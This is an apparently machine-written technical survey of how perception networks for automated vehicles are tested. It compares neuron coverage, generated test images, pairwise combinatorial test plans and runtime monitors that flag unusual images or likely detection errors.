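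Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test images activate, can mislead. Suppose one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A single image containing both activates both neurons, so coverage is complete, even though the tester has never tried a vehicle without a stop sign or a stop sign without a vehicle. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and an image that activated every neuron would test only one of those patterns.

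A short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), had already suggested another explanation for the early successes. Its preliminary experiments indicated that adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural images are sparse there. When a program searches for both coverage and errors, the errors it finds may therefore come from the search for errors rather than from increased coverage.

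In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) studied retraining with four datasets and nine networks. They divided generated images into those that raised neuron coverage and those that did not, then retrained networks on each group. The two sets of retrained networks did not differ significantly in quality. An attack that ignored coverage also found more errors than a search guided by coverage.

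The coverage-guided search still found different errors from the attack. Retraining on the images from either method didn't repair the errors found by the other, even when Yang and colleagues limited the search to the kind of pixel changes the attack uses. A team that wants to find a wide range of errors therefore has some reason to run both, although one finds more.

"Corner case" has another meaning in one of the study's measures. Developers record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data and call anything outside that range a corner-case region. A test covers such a region when it pushes the neuron's output beyond the range. This meaning is closer to the data-based definition than to the error-based one because it doesn't require a wrong output, but it concerns rare neuron activity rather than rare scenes.

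In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, a measure that needs no thresholds and rises as the neurons' outputs become more spread out. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that the measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two images produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two images are still in the test set.

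Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same photographs 20 times, it varied by up to 10.42 per cent. The score also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless defend coverage. They argue that a test set made up entirely of failures can have low coverage if the failures are all alike. They think coverage should show which kinds of behaviour a team hasn't tried, and that a good test set contains ordinary scenes as well as corner cases. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the choice of units crucial, because an engineer can do much more with a list of untested weather conditions than with a list of untested neurons.

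They also question what counts as a fault in these experiments, since most researchers have used adversarial examples. As an alternative, they produced 101 faulty versions of an image classifier by introducing the sort of mistakes developers make. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. Images altered by an attack, but not enough to change the original classifier's answers, exposed only slightly more, 46. A tester who kept only images with wrong outputs would have discarded tests that were useful for checking other versions.

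### Impossible images and lost labels

An altered image can be a bad test because it looks unlike anything the camera would record or because the original image's label no longer fits it. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the published versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest, many of the road scenes turned completely white but kept their old steering angles. The test oracle then reports an error even though a white image has no correct steering angle.

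*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) measured how often generated images are invalid. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images like those in its training set, and used it to estimate how likely each generated image was. They set the limit between valid and invalid at the likelihood that best separated handwritten digits from small pictures of clothing.

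The share of invalid digit images that DeepXplore produced depended heavily on the kind of change. When it blocked part of the image with a rectangle, more than 90 per cent of its images were invalid for all four networks tested. When it added small black patches, fewer than 1 per cent were invalid. Changes in lighting produced 94 per cent invalid images for one network, 63 per cent for another and less than 1 per cent for the remaining two. These figures don't carry over to road scenes.

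Neuron coverage did not reveal the invalid images. For the smallest digit network, DeepXplore's valid images activated 38.5 per cent of the neurons and its invalid images 55.8 per cent. The two groups together also activated 55.8 per cent, so a tester who looked only at coverage could have discarded every valid image without seeing the score change.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), which compares automatic validators with human judges, describes an earlier experiment by Riccio and Tonella in which people judged whether generated images were valid. Images that caused errors were more likely to be invalid if the network under test was good than if it was poor. One plausible reason is that a search has to distort an image further to mislead a good network. If so, a tester can't fairly compare two networks by counting the errors a generator finds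 in each, unless someone also checks the images.

One response is to build the check into the search. The 2021 study on digits adds the autoencoder's estimate to DeepXplore's objective, so the program looks for images that cause an error and also resemble the training data. It keeps only the images that meet both conditions.

This validity check conflicts with the data-based definition of a corner case. If the shuttle's developers recorded no footage at dusk, an autoencoder trained on their images may reject a realistic dusk scene as invalid. The check removes nonsense images, but it can also remove realistic scenes that are missing from the data, which another tester would call corner cases. A team could reduce this problem by training the autoencoder on a much wider collection of road images than the detector's training set.

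Another response is to make the alterations more realistic. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe DeepRoad, a 2018 program that uses a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to make a recorded scene look rainy or snowy. It is not designed to maximise coverage, but its developers used it to find faulty steering that earlier tests had missed. Diffusion models, a newer type of generator that builds an image by removing noise step by step, can produce even more convincing weather.

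Even a realistic generated image may no longer match its original label. A generator that adds a snowstorm might also remove a distant pedestrian, because an empty pavement in snow looks just as natural. The detector would then correctly report nobody, but an oracle using the old label would count a miss. The more convincing the image, the harder it is for a person to notice the mistake without comparing the image with the original.

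The table separates the two problems for a few altered images.

| Altered image | Could the camera record it? | Does the old label still hold? | What a wrong output means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A street scene, slightly darker | Yes | Yes | A corner case under the error-based definition |
| A road scene turned completely white | Yes, if strong light overwhelms the sensor | No, because no steering angle is right | The system needs to recognise that the camera is blinded |
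| A dark patch that hides a pedestrian | Yes, if dirt covers the lens | Only if the label describes the street and not the visible image | It depends on what the tester expects the detector to report |
| Tiny pixel changes calculated by an attack | Almost never by chance | Yes | A weakness that matters mainly for security |

How literally one reads the error-based definition determines whether a wrong output on an impossible image is a corner case. Guérin and colleagues' formula for a model's scope covers only possible inputs for the task, so it excludes images that no camera could record. Excluding them is more useful for road testing, because a team that counts impossible images can extend its list of corner cases indefinitely.

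An unrealistic image can still help a tester find a real weakness. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that real rain may never look exactly like their artificial rain. If a network steers badly in the artificial rain, a tester can check whether it makes the same error on recordings of real rain. A confirmed error would be a corner case under any version of the error-based definition.

### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

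DeepXplore and DeepTest are offline tests, in which the network receives images but doesn't control a vehicle. Pei and colleagues describe a car crashing into a guardrail, which they inferred from one steering angle the network produced for a still image. In a closed-loop test, the network's output controls a real or simulated vehicle, and the vehicle's movement determines what the camera records next. Hanhirova and colleagues' tool runs closed-loop tests in a simulator.

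Each kind of test can flag a case that the other does not. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and a woman stands in the road 40 metres ahead. Kaul and colleagues' formula gives 2.7 metres per second squared as the braking needed to stop in time. If the detector runs at ten frames per second and misses her in a single frame, the braking needed rises only to 2.8. If it misses her in ten frames in a row, the braking needed rises to 4.4, which is above the limit of 4 that they set for a critical miss.

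An offline test that scores each frame separately counts ten misses spread over ten encounters the same as ten consecutive misses in one encounter, although only the second case is dangerous here. Searches that start from unrelated still images are particularly poor at finding such runs, because they never test whether an error persists as the vehicle approaches.

Conversely, small errors that pass an offline test can add up. If a car's heading is off by one degree, it drifts sideways by about 24 centimetres per second at 50 kilometres per hour, or nearly a metre in four seconds. A good steering network will correct the drift when the lane markings shift in the image, but a poor one may let it continue, and the car will then record views that a careful human driver never recorded. DeepTest can't produce that sequence because it makes all its images from recordings of someone else's driving.

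Closed-loop tests in simulation use images from a graphics program, so a detector may miss a simulated pedestrian but detect a real one, or the reverse. Offline tests can use real camera images instead. A team can combine the two by searching for errors offline and then recreating the most serious ones in a simulator or on a test track, though this still misses failures that only arise while the vehicle is moving.

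A wrong perception output may not matter if the vehicle still drives safely. Tian and colleagues evidently thought this was sometimes true, since their false positives include images on which the steering angle broke the relation but was safe. It is fairly easy to tell whether a steering network's wrong output is unsafe, because the output is the manoeuvre. The consequences of a detector's error depend on the rest of the vehicle and on how it is being driven.

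If the shuttle in the example were travelling at 30 kilometres per hour instead of 50, it would need to brake at only 1.2 metres per second squared after the same ten missed frames. It would stop safely, so a team that counted only unsafe manoeuvres would have no corner case to report. If the town later raised the shuttle's speed limit to 50, the same error would become critical. Recording missed frames even when the shuttle stops safely would let the team find the problem before the limit changed.

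## Experiments that cover combinations of conditions

Under the combination-based definition, a tester can write the test plan before running any model. The tester lists the conditions that matter, gives each one a few values, excludes the combinations that can't occur, and then picks scenes so that every remaining combination of t values appears in at least one scene. Software engineers call this combinatorial testing, or pairwise testing when t is 2. The t-way coverage of a set of scenes is the share of those combinations that it contains.

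### Six conditions with four values each

Suppose the shuttle's testers settle on this list.

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Bright sun, overcast, low sun, dusk |
| Weather | Dry, light haze, drizzle, heavy rain |
| Clothing | Pale, dark, patterned, high-visibility |
| Carried object | None, open umbrella, suitcase, mattress |
| Share of the body hidden | None, a quarter, half, three quarters |
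| Distance | 10, 20, 30 or 50 metres |

Testing every combination of six conditions with four values each would take 4⁶ = 4,096 scenes. The conditions form 15 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are only 240 value pairs to cover. A single scene has one value for each condition, so it covers 15 value pairs. Covering them all would therefore take at least 240 / 15 = 16 scenes, and more if any scenes repeated a value pair.

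Sixteen scenes aren't enough. No pair of values could occur twice, so each value would appear in exactly four scenes. Any given scene would then share each of its six values with three other scenes. These would all have to be different scenes, because one that shared two values would repeat a pair. The plan would therefore need 6 × 3 = 18 other scenes, but it has only 15.

Mathematicians call such a pairwise plan a covering array. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 19 scenes as the smallest possible plan for six conditions with four values each. A seventh condition would quadruple the number of full combinations to 16,384 but increase the smallest pairwise plan to only 21 scenes.

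The plan is short because it leaves out most of the larger combinations. For example, the woman with the umbrella might be half hidden by a van at dusk in heavy rain. The 19 scenes include all six pairs of these conditions, such as dusk with heavy rain, but perhaps in six different scenes. The four conditions have 256 combinations of values, and 19 scenes can contain at most 19 of them, or about 7 per cent. Covering every combination of three values takes 64 scenes, and every combination of four takes at least 256. The glare on Koopman's icy road would need only ice and a low sun, so a pairwise plan would include it if the scene also had a pedestrian for the glare to hide.

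### A jaywalking child in 21 tests

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020), at the supplier Bosch, used a similar list in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. Their work was part of KI Absicherung, the project that defined corner cases by errors. In their scene, a child crosses illegally in front of a car at an intersection. Ten conditions, including the time of day, the street surface, haze and the person's contrast with the background, give 11,520 combinations. They assumed that a wet or icy street always has reflections, which reduces the total to 9,216. They then generated the tests with PICT, an open-source program.

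| Values combined (t) | Tests | Share of the 9,216 possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 73 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 210 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 1,224 | 13% |
| 8 | 4,393 | 48% |

For comparison, they also picked tests at random. Twenty-one random tests missed about 28 of the 321 value pairs, 50 missed about three, and 100 usually missed no more than two. They meant the random tests to imitate untargeted driving, but real driving would probably miss more pairs. A test car drives on dry streets at noon far more often than on ice at night, whereas the random draws apparently gave every value the same chance.

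A combination that seems impossible may still occur. If the shuttle's testers exclude bright sun with heavy rain, their plan may not include any sun showers. Their pairwise coverage can still be 100 per cent, because excluded pairs are not counted in the total. Gladisch and colleagues included the rule about reflections only as an illustration, and a team would have to check each such rule against real footage.

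PICT's output is also only a table of descriptions, so somebody has to render, stage or find an image for each row. A description such as "dusk" still covers a wide range of brightness. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a second step in which software samples exact values from each range, often according to how frequently they occur in the real world.

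### Evidence from ordinary software

The argument for a small t comes from conventional programs. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions had to coincide before a known fault caused a failure. For example, one ventilator could fail when two conditions coincided, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres per minute.

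One study compared 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data with the results of earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97 per cent of the faults, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions to occur together. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six. If every fault in a program needs at most t conditions, testing all combinations of t values is about as good as exhaustive testing.

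NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the "interaction rule". It recommends covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance and warns that testing pairs alone is not enough. For example, according to Kuhn and colleagues, pairwise tests of the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission found more than 80 per cent of two kinds of planning bug but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interfaces.

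The figures may also somewhat overstate the share of faults that need only a few conditions. Only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough detail to analyse. A fault that needs eight conditions will seldom occur, and engineers may never work out the cause when it does, so records of diagnosed faults probably over-represent simple ones. Kuhn described the evidence as "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

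A programmer writes a rule in these programs that mentions two or three variables, so a mistake in the rule usually involves only those variables. A neural network that detects pedestrians, by contrast, has no variable for dusk or for umbrellas. Its output depends on all the pixels together, and nothing in its construction limits how many conditions can contribute to a missed pedestrian.

Kuhn and colleagues also assume that each condition has a small set of distinct values. Testers group the values of a continuous quantity into classes and assume that a correct result for one value holds for its whole class. That assumption is often reasonable for a ventilator setting, but a detector can find one woman at dusk and miss another who fits the same description. In the earlier example of a million frames, the detector would pass a single test of the rare combination four times out of five, and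 testers would need 14 separate images for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss. They would need about 3,000 images for the same chance with the haze, where the detector missed one in a thousand.

### Changes that are harmless one at a time

In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) proposed that NIST's rule also applies to neural networks. They tested three steering networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Autumn, from the same contest as the networks DeepTest used. They combined image changes pairwise, whereas DeepTest had combined them by a partly random search.

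One experiment used 19 road images and seven kinds of change, such as blur, brightness and rotation, each at ten settings. For each image, the researchers kept only the settings that, applied alone, moved every network's steering angle by no more than 2.5 degrees. They then generated a pairwise test plan from the remaining settings. For one image, 95 of the 121 combined tests moved Chauffeur's angle by more than 2.5 degrees, and 29 moved Autumn's by more than that. More than half of the tests exceeded this limit on seven of the 19 images for Chauffeur and on six for Autumn.

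The experiment shows that changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, which is the main reason to test combinations. It doesn't show that testing pairs is enough, because a test image could combine up to seven changes, and a failure may have needed five of them. Some failures may not involve any interaction, since two changes that each move the predicted angle by 2 degrees could add up to 4. As with DeepTest, some changes may also have altered the correct angle.

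For that last case, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the three networks with each other. On 12 of the 19 images, the networks disagreed by more than 2.5 degrees in over 90 per cent of the tests. These disagreements may not all be due to the changes made to the images, because the networks can disagree about the original image too. In the one example for which the paper gives the angles, they were 5.3 degrees apart on the unaltered image. With a limit of 7.5 degrees, 69 of that image's 121 tests still failed, which is better evidence that the changes mattered.

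A stricter test is to run every combination and then check what a pairwise plan would have missed. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about photographs. It used five kinds of image damage and five kinds of typing error, each at four strengths, for a total of 400 combinations per question. Four models were given 1,500 questions.

For the two Qwen models, 26 to 29 per cent of the questions that passed all 40 single changes failed under at least one combination of changes. A pairwise plan of 25 tests per question found only 53 to 57 per cent of these questions. Running the strongest changes first found 65 to 68 per cent with the same number of tests, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80 per cent.

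Pairwise testing missed nearly half of the vulnerable questions, whereas it would have missed only 3 per cent of the faults in the medical devices. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests failed, so a vulnerable question failed on average in no more than about nine of its 400 combinations. Typing errors have no equivalent in a street scene, and the percentages may be quite different for a pedestrian detector. Still, pairwise testing was not enough here, and this experiment is more direct evidence about neural networks than the medical device faults are.

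The combinations with both changes at full strength correspond to the corners in the old engineering picture. Each question had 25 such combinations. Among the Qwen questions that passed all of them, 11 to 14 per cent failed at some milder combination, so testing only the extremes would have missed those failures.

The experiment also shows that the number of combinations needed for pairwise coverage depends on how the tester lists the conditions, so a claim of full pairwise coverage means little without that list. Wan and Wang treated the kind of image damage, its strength, the kind of typing error and its strength as four conditions. If they had treated the 20 damaged images and the 20 misspelt questions as the values of two conditions, pairwise coverage would have required all 400 combinations.

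*TestifAI* (2026) presents more encouraging evidence. Its method uses the results for pairs of changes to estimate the results for combinations of three and four, with an aggregate error below 7 per cent on five vision and language benchmarks. This and Wan and Wang's result can both be true, because an average over many images may be easy to predict from pairs even if the particular images that fail are not. A tester looking for corner cases under the error-based definition wants to find those particular images.

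Some errors may occur only when more than two conditions are combined. RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023* (2023), a conference newsletter, reports that Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues found an image classifier that was systematically wrong about small orange minivans photographed from behind in front of a snowy forest. Each of the five attributes is ordinary. If the error occurs only when all five are present, a pairwise plan would probably miss it, but it is unclear from the description whether a green minivan in the same place would cause the same error.

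### Where the list of conditions comes from

A plain list of conditions becomes awkward as it grows, because a realistic one needs many rules to exclude combinations such as an umbrella in a scene without a pedestrian. An ontology records how things are related, for instance that an umbrella is something a person carries and that a person is a kind of road user. Software can then turn the kinds of thing into values and the relations into rules that exclude combinations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that operational design domains are too complex for tree-like lists and notes that ontologies have become increasingly popular for describing them.

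Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a framework by Li and colleagues that starts from an ontology of driving, with entries such as the slope, surface and lane type of a road. The framework converts the ontology into conditions and values, generates combinations of them, and runs these as concrete tests. The method is particularly useful for road layouts. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts sufficiently, while a plan built from an ontology can include them deliberately.

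A test plan can't cover a condition that nobody listed, however the experts organise the list. Rambo was the steadiest of the three networks in the pairwise experiment, and with a limit of 5 degrees it passed every test on 16 of the 19 images. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues had borrowed only DeepTest's seven simple image changes and not its fog, which caused most of Rambo's errors in DeepTest's main results. A team that relied on the pairwise results alone could easily have chosen Rambo for a foggy town.

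*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the handwritten list of conditions with the short series of numbers from which an image generator makes each picture, and combines those instead. Coverage then depends on what the generator has learned rather than on what experts remember. A generator trained without foggy images is unlikely to produce fog. As with neuron coverage, an engineer can't tell from an untested combination of numbers what to film.

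### Coverage before there is a model

The strongest argument for combination coverage is that a team can measure it before it has a detector. Gladisch and colleagues measured it on Cityscapes, a public collection of street images with every pixel labelled by people. They treated each of 34 labels, such as person, truck or tunnel, as a condition that is either present or absent, which gives 2,244 possible pairs of values for two different labels. The 2,307 training images they analysed covered 89.8 per cent of these pairs, and the 464 validation images covered 82.9 per cent. A larger dataset from Audi, with 10,557 images and 38 labels, covered 96.4 per cent of its pairs.

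Part of the shortfall in Cityscapes comes from labels that never vary, such as the one for the recording car. Other gaps matter more, such as the lack of tunnels in the validation set, which meant nobody could use it to check a network in one. A team that finds such a gap can plan a drive through a tunnel or add synthetic images, as Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025) propose for driving data.

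A team can also extend a test plan when it adds a new condition. Gladisch and colleagues had planned 420 tests for 15 properties of roads and lanes when they decided to add road friction. All the earlier tests had normal friction, and 63 new ones were enough to restore full pairwise coverage. If the earlier tests had varied friction at random, the team would usually have needed no new tests.

A high coverage percentage is still weak evidence about safety. The Cityscapes analysis counted a label as present if it filled 50 pixels, so a distant figure and a child in front of the bumper counted equally. Gladisch and colleagues did not run a detector on any of the images, so their study can't show whether better coverage finds more errors.

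Coverage doesn't provide a failure rate either. If the shuttle's detector misses the pedestrian in two of the 19 scenes, that doesn't mean it misses 11 per cent of pedestrians in town, because the plan tests heavy rain about as often as dry weather. To estimate a rate, the team would need to know how often each combination occurs and to test many images of each. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers combinations of two or three values and also sets a minimum number of tests for each chosen group of conditions, which partly meets the second need.

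Many of the covered scenes may also be easy. A detector might find all 19 pedestrians, so the team would have run its tests without finding an error. Under the combination-based definition, this still counts as a success. But testing in the order that Wan and Wang learned from other models' failures exposed far more vulnerable questions than pairwise plans did with the same number of tests. A team that already has failure records should probably use them to decide what to test first, and use coverage to see what it has left out.

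Some newer measures combine the two approaches. *WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage score for simulated driving, is a weighted average of how many individual values and how many pairs of values a set of tests contains. With equal weights, a set that contains all the individual values but only 60 per cent of the pairs scores 80 per cent. The conditions include the operational design domain, the kind of interaction between road users and the way the vehicle fails. Including failures directs testers towards new kinds of failure, but it also means they have to run the vehicle before they can calculate the score. A better vehicle could score lower on the same scenes because it would fail in fewer ways.

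A list that contains only scene conditions stays the same when the detector changes, so the town could test two suppliers' shuttles on the same 19 scenes. It might find that one detector misses the pedestrian in scenes 4 and 11 and the other does in scenes 11 and 17. If the town instead searched for each detector's errors separately, it would get two unrelated collections of images, and one might be larger only because the search for it took longer. The town should film new images for the same 19 descriptions each time, because a supplier that has seen the old ones can train its detector on them.

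## Measurements of whether unusual inputs cause errors

Several research groups have measured how far unusual inputs overlap with the inputs that perception models get wrong. They score each input by how much it differs from the training data, check whether the model gets it wrong, and compare the results. If the unusual inputs and the errors matched exactly, a tester could search for either and find the same images, and the dispute over definitions would hardly matter.

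Much of this work comes from designing runtime monitors. A monitor's recall is the share of the network's errors that it rejects, and its precision is the share of its rejections that are errors. A monitor that rejected every image would have perfect recall, but it would never let the vehicle drive.

In these experiments, "unusual" means unlike the training data, so they mainly test the data-based definition of a corner case. None of the researchers sorted images by combinations of ordinary conditions, and a rare combination of familiar things may closely resemble the training data.

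### A perfect detector of unusual images

Guérin and colleagues asked how many errors a monitor would catch if it recognised every unusual image and never rejected an ordinary one. No such monitor exists, but they could simulate one because they knew where each test image came from. They used three collections of small images, two of everyday things and one of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unusual images, making 27 pairings, and ran two network architectures on each.

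Three of the nine sets contained things the network had no label for, such as house numbers when its labels covered only animals and vehicles. Three others contained copies of the ordinary test images made brighter, blurrier or coarser. The last three contained copies altered by attacks that mislead networks.

For things without a label, precision was 1 by definition, because the network could not give a right answer. Median recall over 18 experiments was below 0.93, so the perfect detector usually missed more than 7 per cent of the errors, all of them on ordinary test images. On the altered copies, recall was even lower, and precision dropped considerably because the networks classified many of these images correctly.

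A monitor that rejects unusual images will stop the shuttle in a light haze even when the network handles those images well. If the monitor accepts ordinary images that the network gets wrong, the shuttle keeps driving towards the man in the pale shirt.

In one example, Guérin and colleagues brightened in steps the test images of CIFAR10, a standard image collection with ten classes. The images are otherwise identical, so the extra errors must come from the brightness. The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracies if a test contains equal numbers of original and brightened images and the monitor rejects all the brightened images and no others.

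| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy | Monitor's precision | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The accuracy falls at every step, with no clear point separating ordinary images from unusual ones. At a factor of 2, the network still gets four in five images right, so teams could reasonably disagree about whether these images are unusual.

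The recall also depends on the mix of images. If only one image in 100 were brightened, by a factor of 3, the same perfect detector would catch about 7 per cent of the errors, because nearly all errors would occur on ordinary images. This mix is closer to driving than an even split, because a vehicle's camera records ordinary scenes most of the time.

Real monitors detect unusual images imperfectly, and those that do it best aren't necessarily the best at catching errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on every pairing of image set and network, and the rankings for the two tasks differed. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, records the range of a network's internal values on the training images and rejects any image whose values fall outside that range. It had the highest recall for errors but not for unusual images. A simple version caught 75 per cent of errors on average, and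 77 per cent when the researchers left out the training images that the network had misclassified. Its precision was 68 per cent in both cases.

Most monitors also need a threshold, which is hard to choose without knowing what kind of unusual image will appear. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) set thresholds for 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitoring method, and tested each against nine kinds of unusual image. The monitors did best when the images used to set the threshold included the kind they would face. Adding the eight other kinds instead brought no overall benefit. In 116 of 864 early runs, a standard scoring rule led to a threshold that rejected every image.

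### Fog, rain and other cities

In a related test on street scenes, Schmidt and colleagues trained segmentation networks on the Cityscapes images. They then scored other images with a version of their density measure that fits a statistical model to one network's internal responses to Cityscapes.

A common summary of such a score is the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random unusual image above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The AUROC was 99.8 per cent for street scenes from India. It was 99.9 per cent both for ACDC, a collection of real fog, rain, snow and night scenes, and for A2D2, Audi's recordings from Germany, which the researchers seem to have included as a minor change of surroundings.

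These figures show only that the network responds differently to these images. Schmidt and colleagues did not measure segmentation errors on these datasets, so the networks may have segmented some of them well. The score may even reflect differences between cameras. It did slightly worse on artificial rain, at 99.1 per cent, and the researchers think a difference in camera sensors probably explains this.

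They measured both unusualness and accuracy only for artificial fog, which they added to Cityscapes images at three densities. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of false alarms when the threshold is set for 95 per cent recall. The last two columns give the mIoU of two networks, P2F and U3HS. The mIoU is the average percentage overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class.

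| Fog | AUROC | False-positive rate | mIoU, P2F | mIoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 67.81 | 84.25 | 75.79 | 58.81 |
| Medium | 87.21 | 44.82 | 73.64 | 56.18 |
| Densest | 98.50 | 6.96 | 68.49 | 51.89 |

Denser fog was easier to detect and lowered both networks' mIoU more. Schmidt and colleagues report correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the false-positive rate and these mIoU scores. But the comparison covers only three fog levels, and almost any two quantities that fall steadily over three steps will correlate strongly. It also has no clear-weather mIoU, so it doesn't show how much the lightest fog lowered performance.

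In the table, similar gains in detectability came with different losses of accuracy, even for one network and one kind of weather. From the lightest fog to the medium fog, the false-positive rate fell by 39 percentage points and P2F's mIoU fell by about 2 points. From the medium fog to the densest, the false-positive rate fell by 38 points and its mIoU fell by about 5.

In another experiment, the networks had to mark unexpected obstacles on the road, such as lost cargo, with and without artificial fog. The average precision of U3HS fell from 55.8 per cent in clear images to 50.1 per cent in the densest fog, while that of P2F rose slightly, from 66.6 to 69.6 per cent. The fog again became easier to detect as it thickened, so the images grew more unusual without making this task harder for P2F.

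### Missed people and vehicles in familiar scenes

A vehicle also makes errors in places that resemble its training data. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, looked for signs of such errors in a lidar detector on nuScenes. They counted a frame as an error if, in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, the detector missed a road user or misplaced one by more than 3 metres. Of 6,019 test frames, 918 (15 per cent) were errors.

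One of their scores was a frame's average squared distance from the 50 most similar error-free training frames, measured on a summary of the detector's internal responses. It ranked a frame with a miss above one without only 62 per cent of the time. Schmidt and colleagues' similar nearest-neighbour score separated A2D2 from Cityscapes 99.9 per cent of the time. The sensors and networks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that recognising an unfamiliar source is much easier than predicting a missed cyclist.

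Yatbaz and colleagues then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's failures. It reached 69 per cent using one frame at a time and 70 per cent using four consecutive frames. To catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, the four-frame version also had to flag 76 per cent of the frames without one, so it would have raised an alarm in almost four out of five frames.

Results for detecting people are similar. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether monitors could detect when the object detector YOLOv8 had missed a person. On ordinary photographs from COCO, a general-purpose image collection, three measures of unusualness had AUROCs between 52.5 and 54.3 per cent, hardly better than guessing. On a second set that included cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather, the same measures had AUROCs between 52.4 and 68.9 per cent.

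The researchers' own monitor compares the detector's internal responses with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. It learned from labelled examples of missed people and reached 92.9 per cent on the ordinary photographs and 80.3 per cent on the second set. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the other three monitors favours theirs, because the others were trained without examples of failures.

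The 92.9 per cent may also be easier to reach than it looks. An image counts as unsafe if the detector misses anyone in it, and the detector found only 64 per cent of the people overall. A photograph of ten people will therefore almost always count as unsafe, and a monitor can score well partly by recognising crowds.

How many people YOLOv8 found depended more on the kind of change than on whether there was one. It found 13 per cent of the people in cartoons and 10 per cent of those in tattoos. In images with rain, snow or fog, it found 66 per cent, slightly more than in the ordinary photographs. The weather images were different from the ordinary ones, so the people in them may have been larger or less hidden, but the weather clearly didn't make this set harder overall.

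### Uncertainty as a warning sign

A monitor can also use the model's uncertainty to look for errors. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a network several times on the same image, switching off randomly chosen units each time. Another, a deep ensemble, runs several networks trained from different random starting points. In both cases, widely varying outputs indicate uncertainty.

Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues (2024), in *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, used the first method to look for error-based corner cases. They counted a predicted object as a corner case if its class was wrong, it overlapped only loosely with the real object, or both. They measured how much the class, box and outline of each predicted object varied between runs and trained a classifier to sort the predictions into correct ones, three kinds of corner case and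 false detections.

The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.5 with ten runs. Most individual uncertainty measures correlated very weakly with how well the predicted object matched the real one. Uncertainty therefore provided some information about errors, but not enough to sort them reliably.

The method also can't find a missed object, because there is no prediction whose uncertainty it could measure. With ten runs per image on nuImages, a collection of driving images, the network made 17,223 predictions that counted as corner cases and missed 18,542 labelled objects. The woman in the dark coat would be among those missed. A high uncertainty score doesn't show whether an error matters for driving, either. Heidecker and colleagues leave that to future relevance measures. Breitenstein and colleagues address relevance for segmentation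 in *What Does Really Count*.

Even so, the score may help developers choose training data. Heidecker and colleagues trained a network on a quarter of the nuImages training set, then added other images only if they contained a predicted corner case. After four rounds, the network did better than one trained on the full set, with about 10 per cent fewer images. Few images were left out because almost every image contained a predicted corner case. The researchers had not yet checked whether the result was statistically consistent.

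Uncertainty predicted failures much better in a driving simulator. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) studied 265 cases in which a car steered by a network trained in sunshine left the road. Some happened in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and some in milder rain, fog or snow. Others happened in sunny weather because the network was faulty, for example from poor training.

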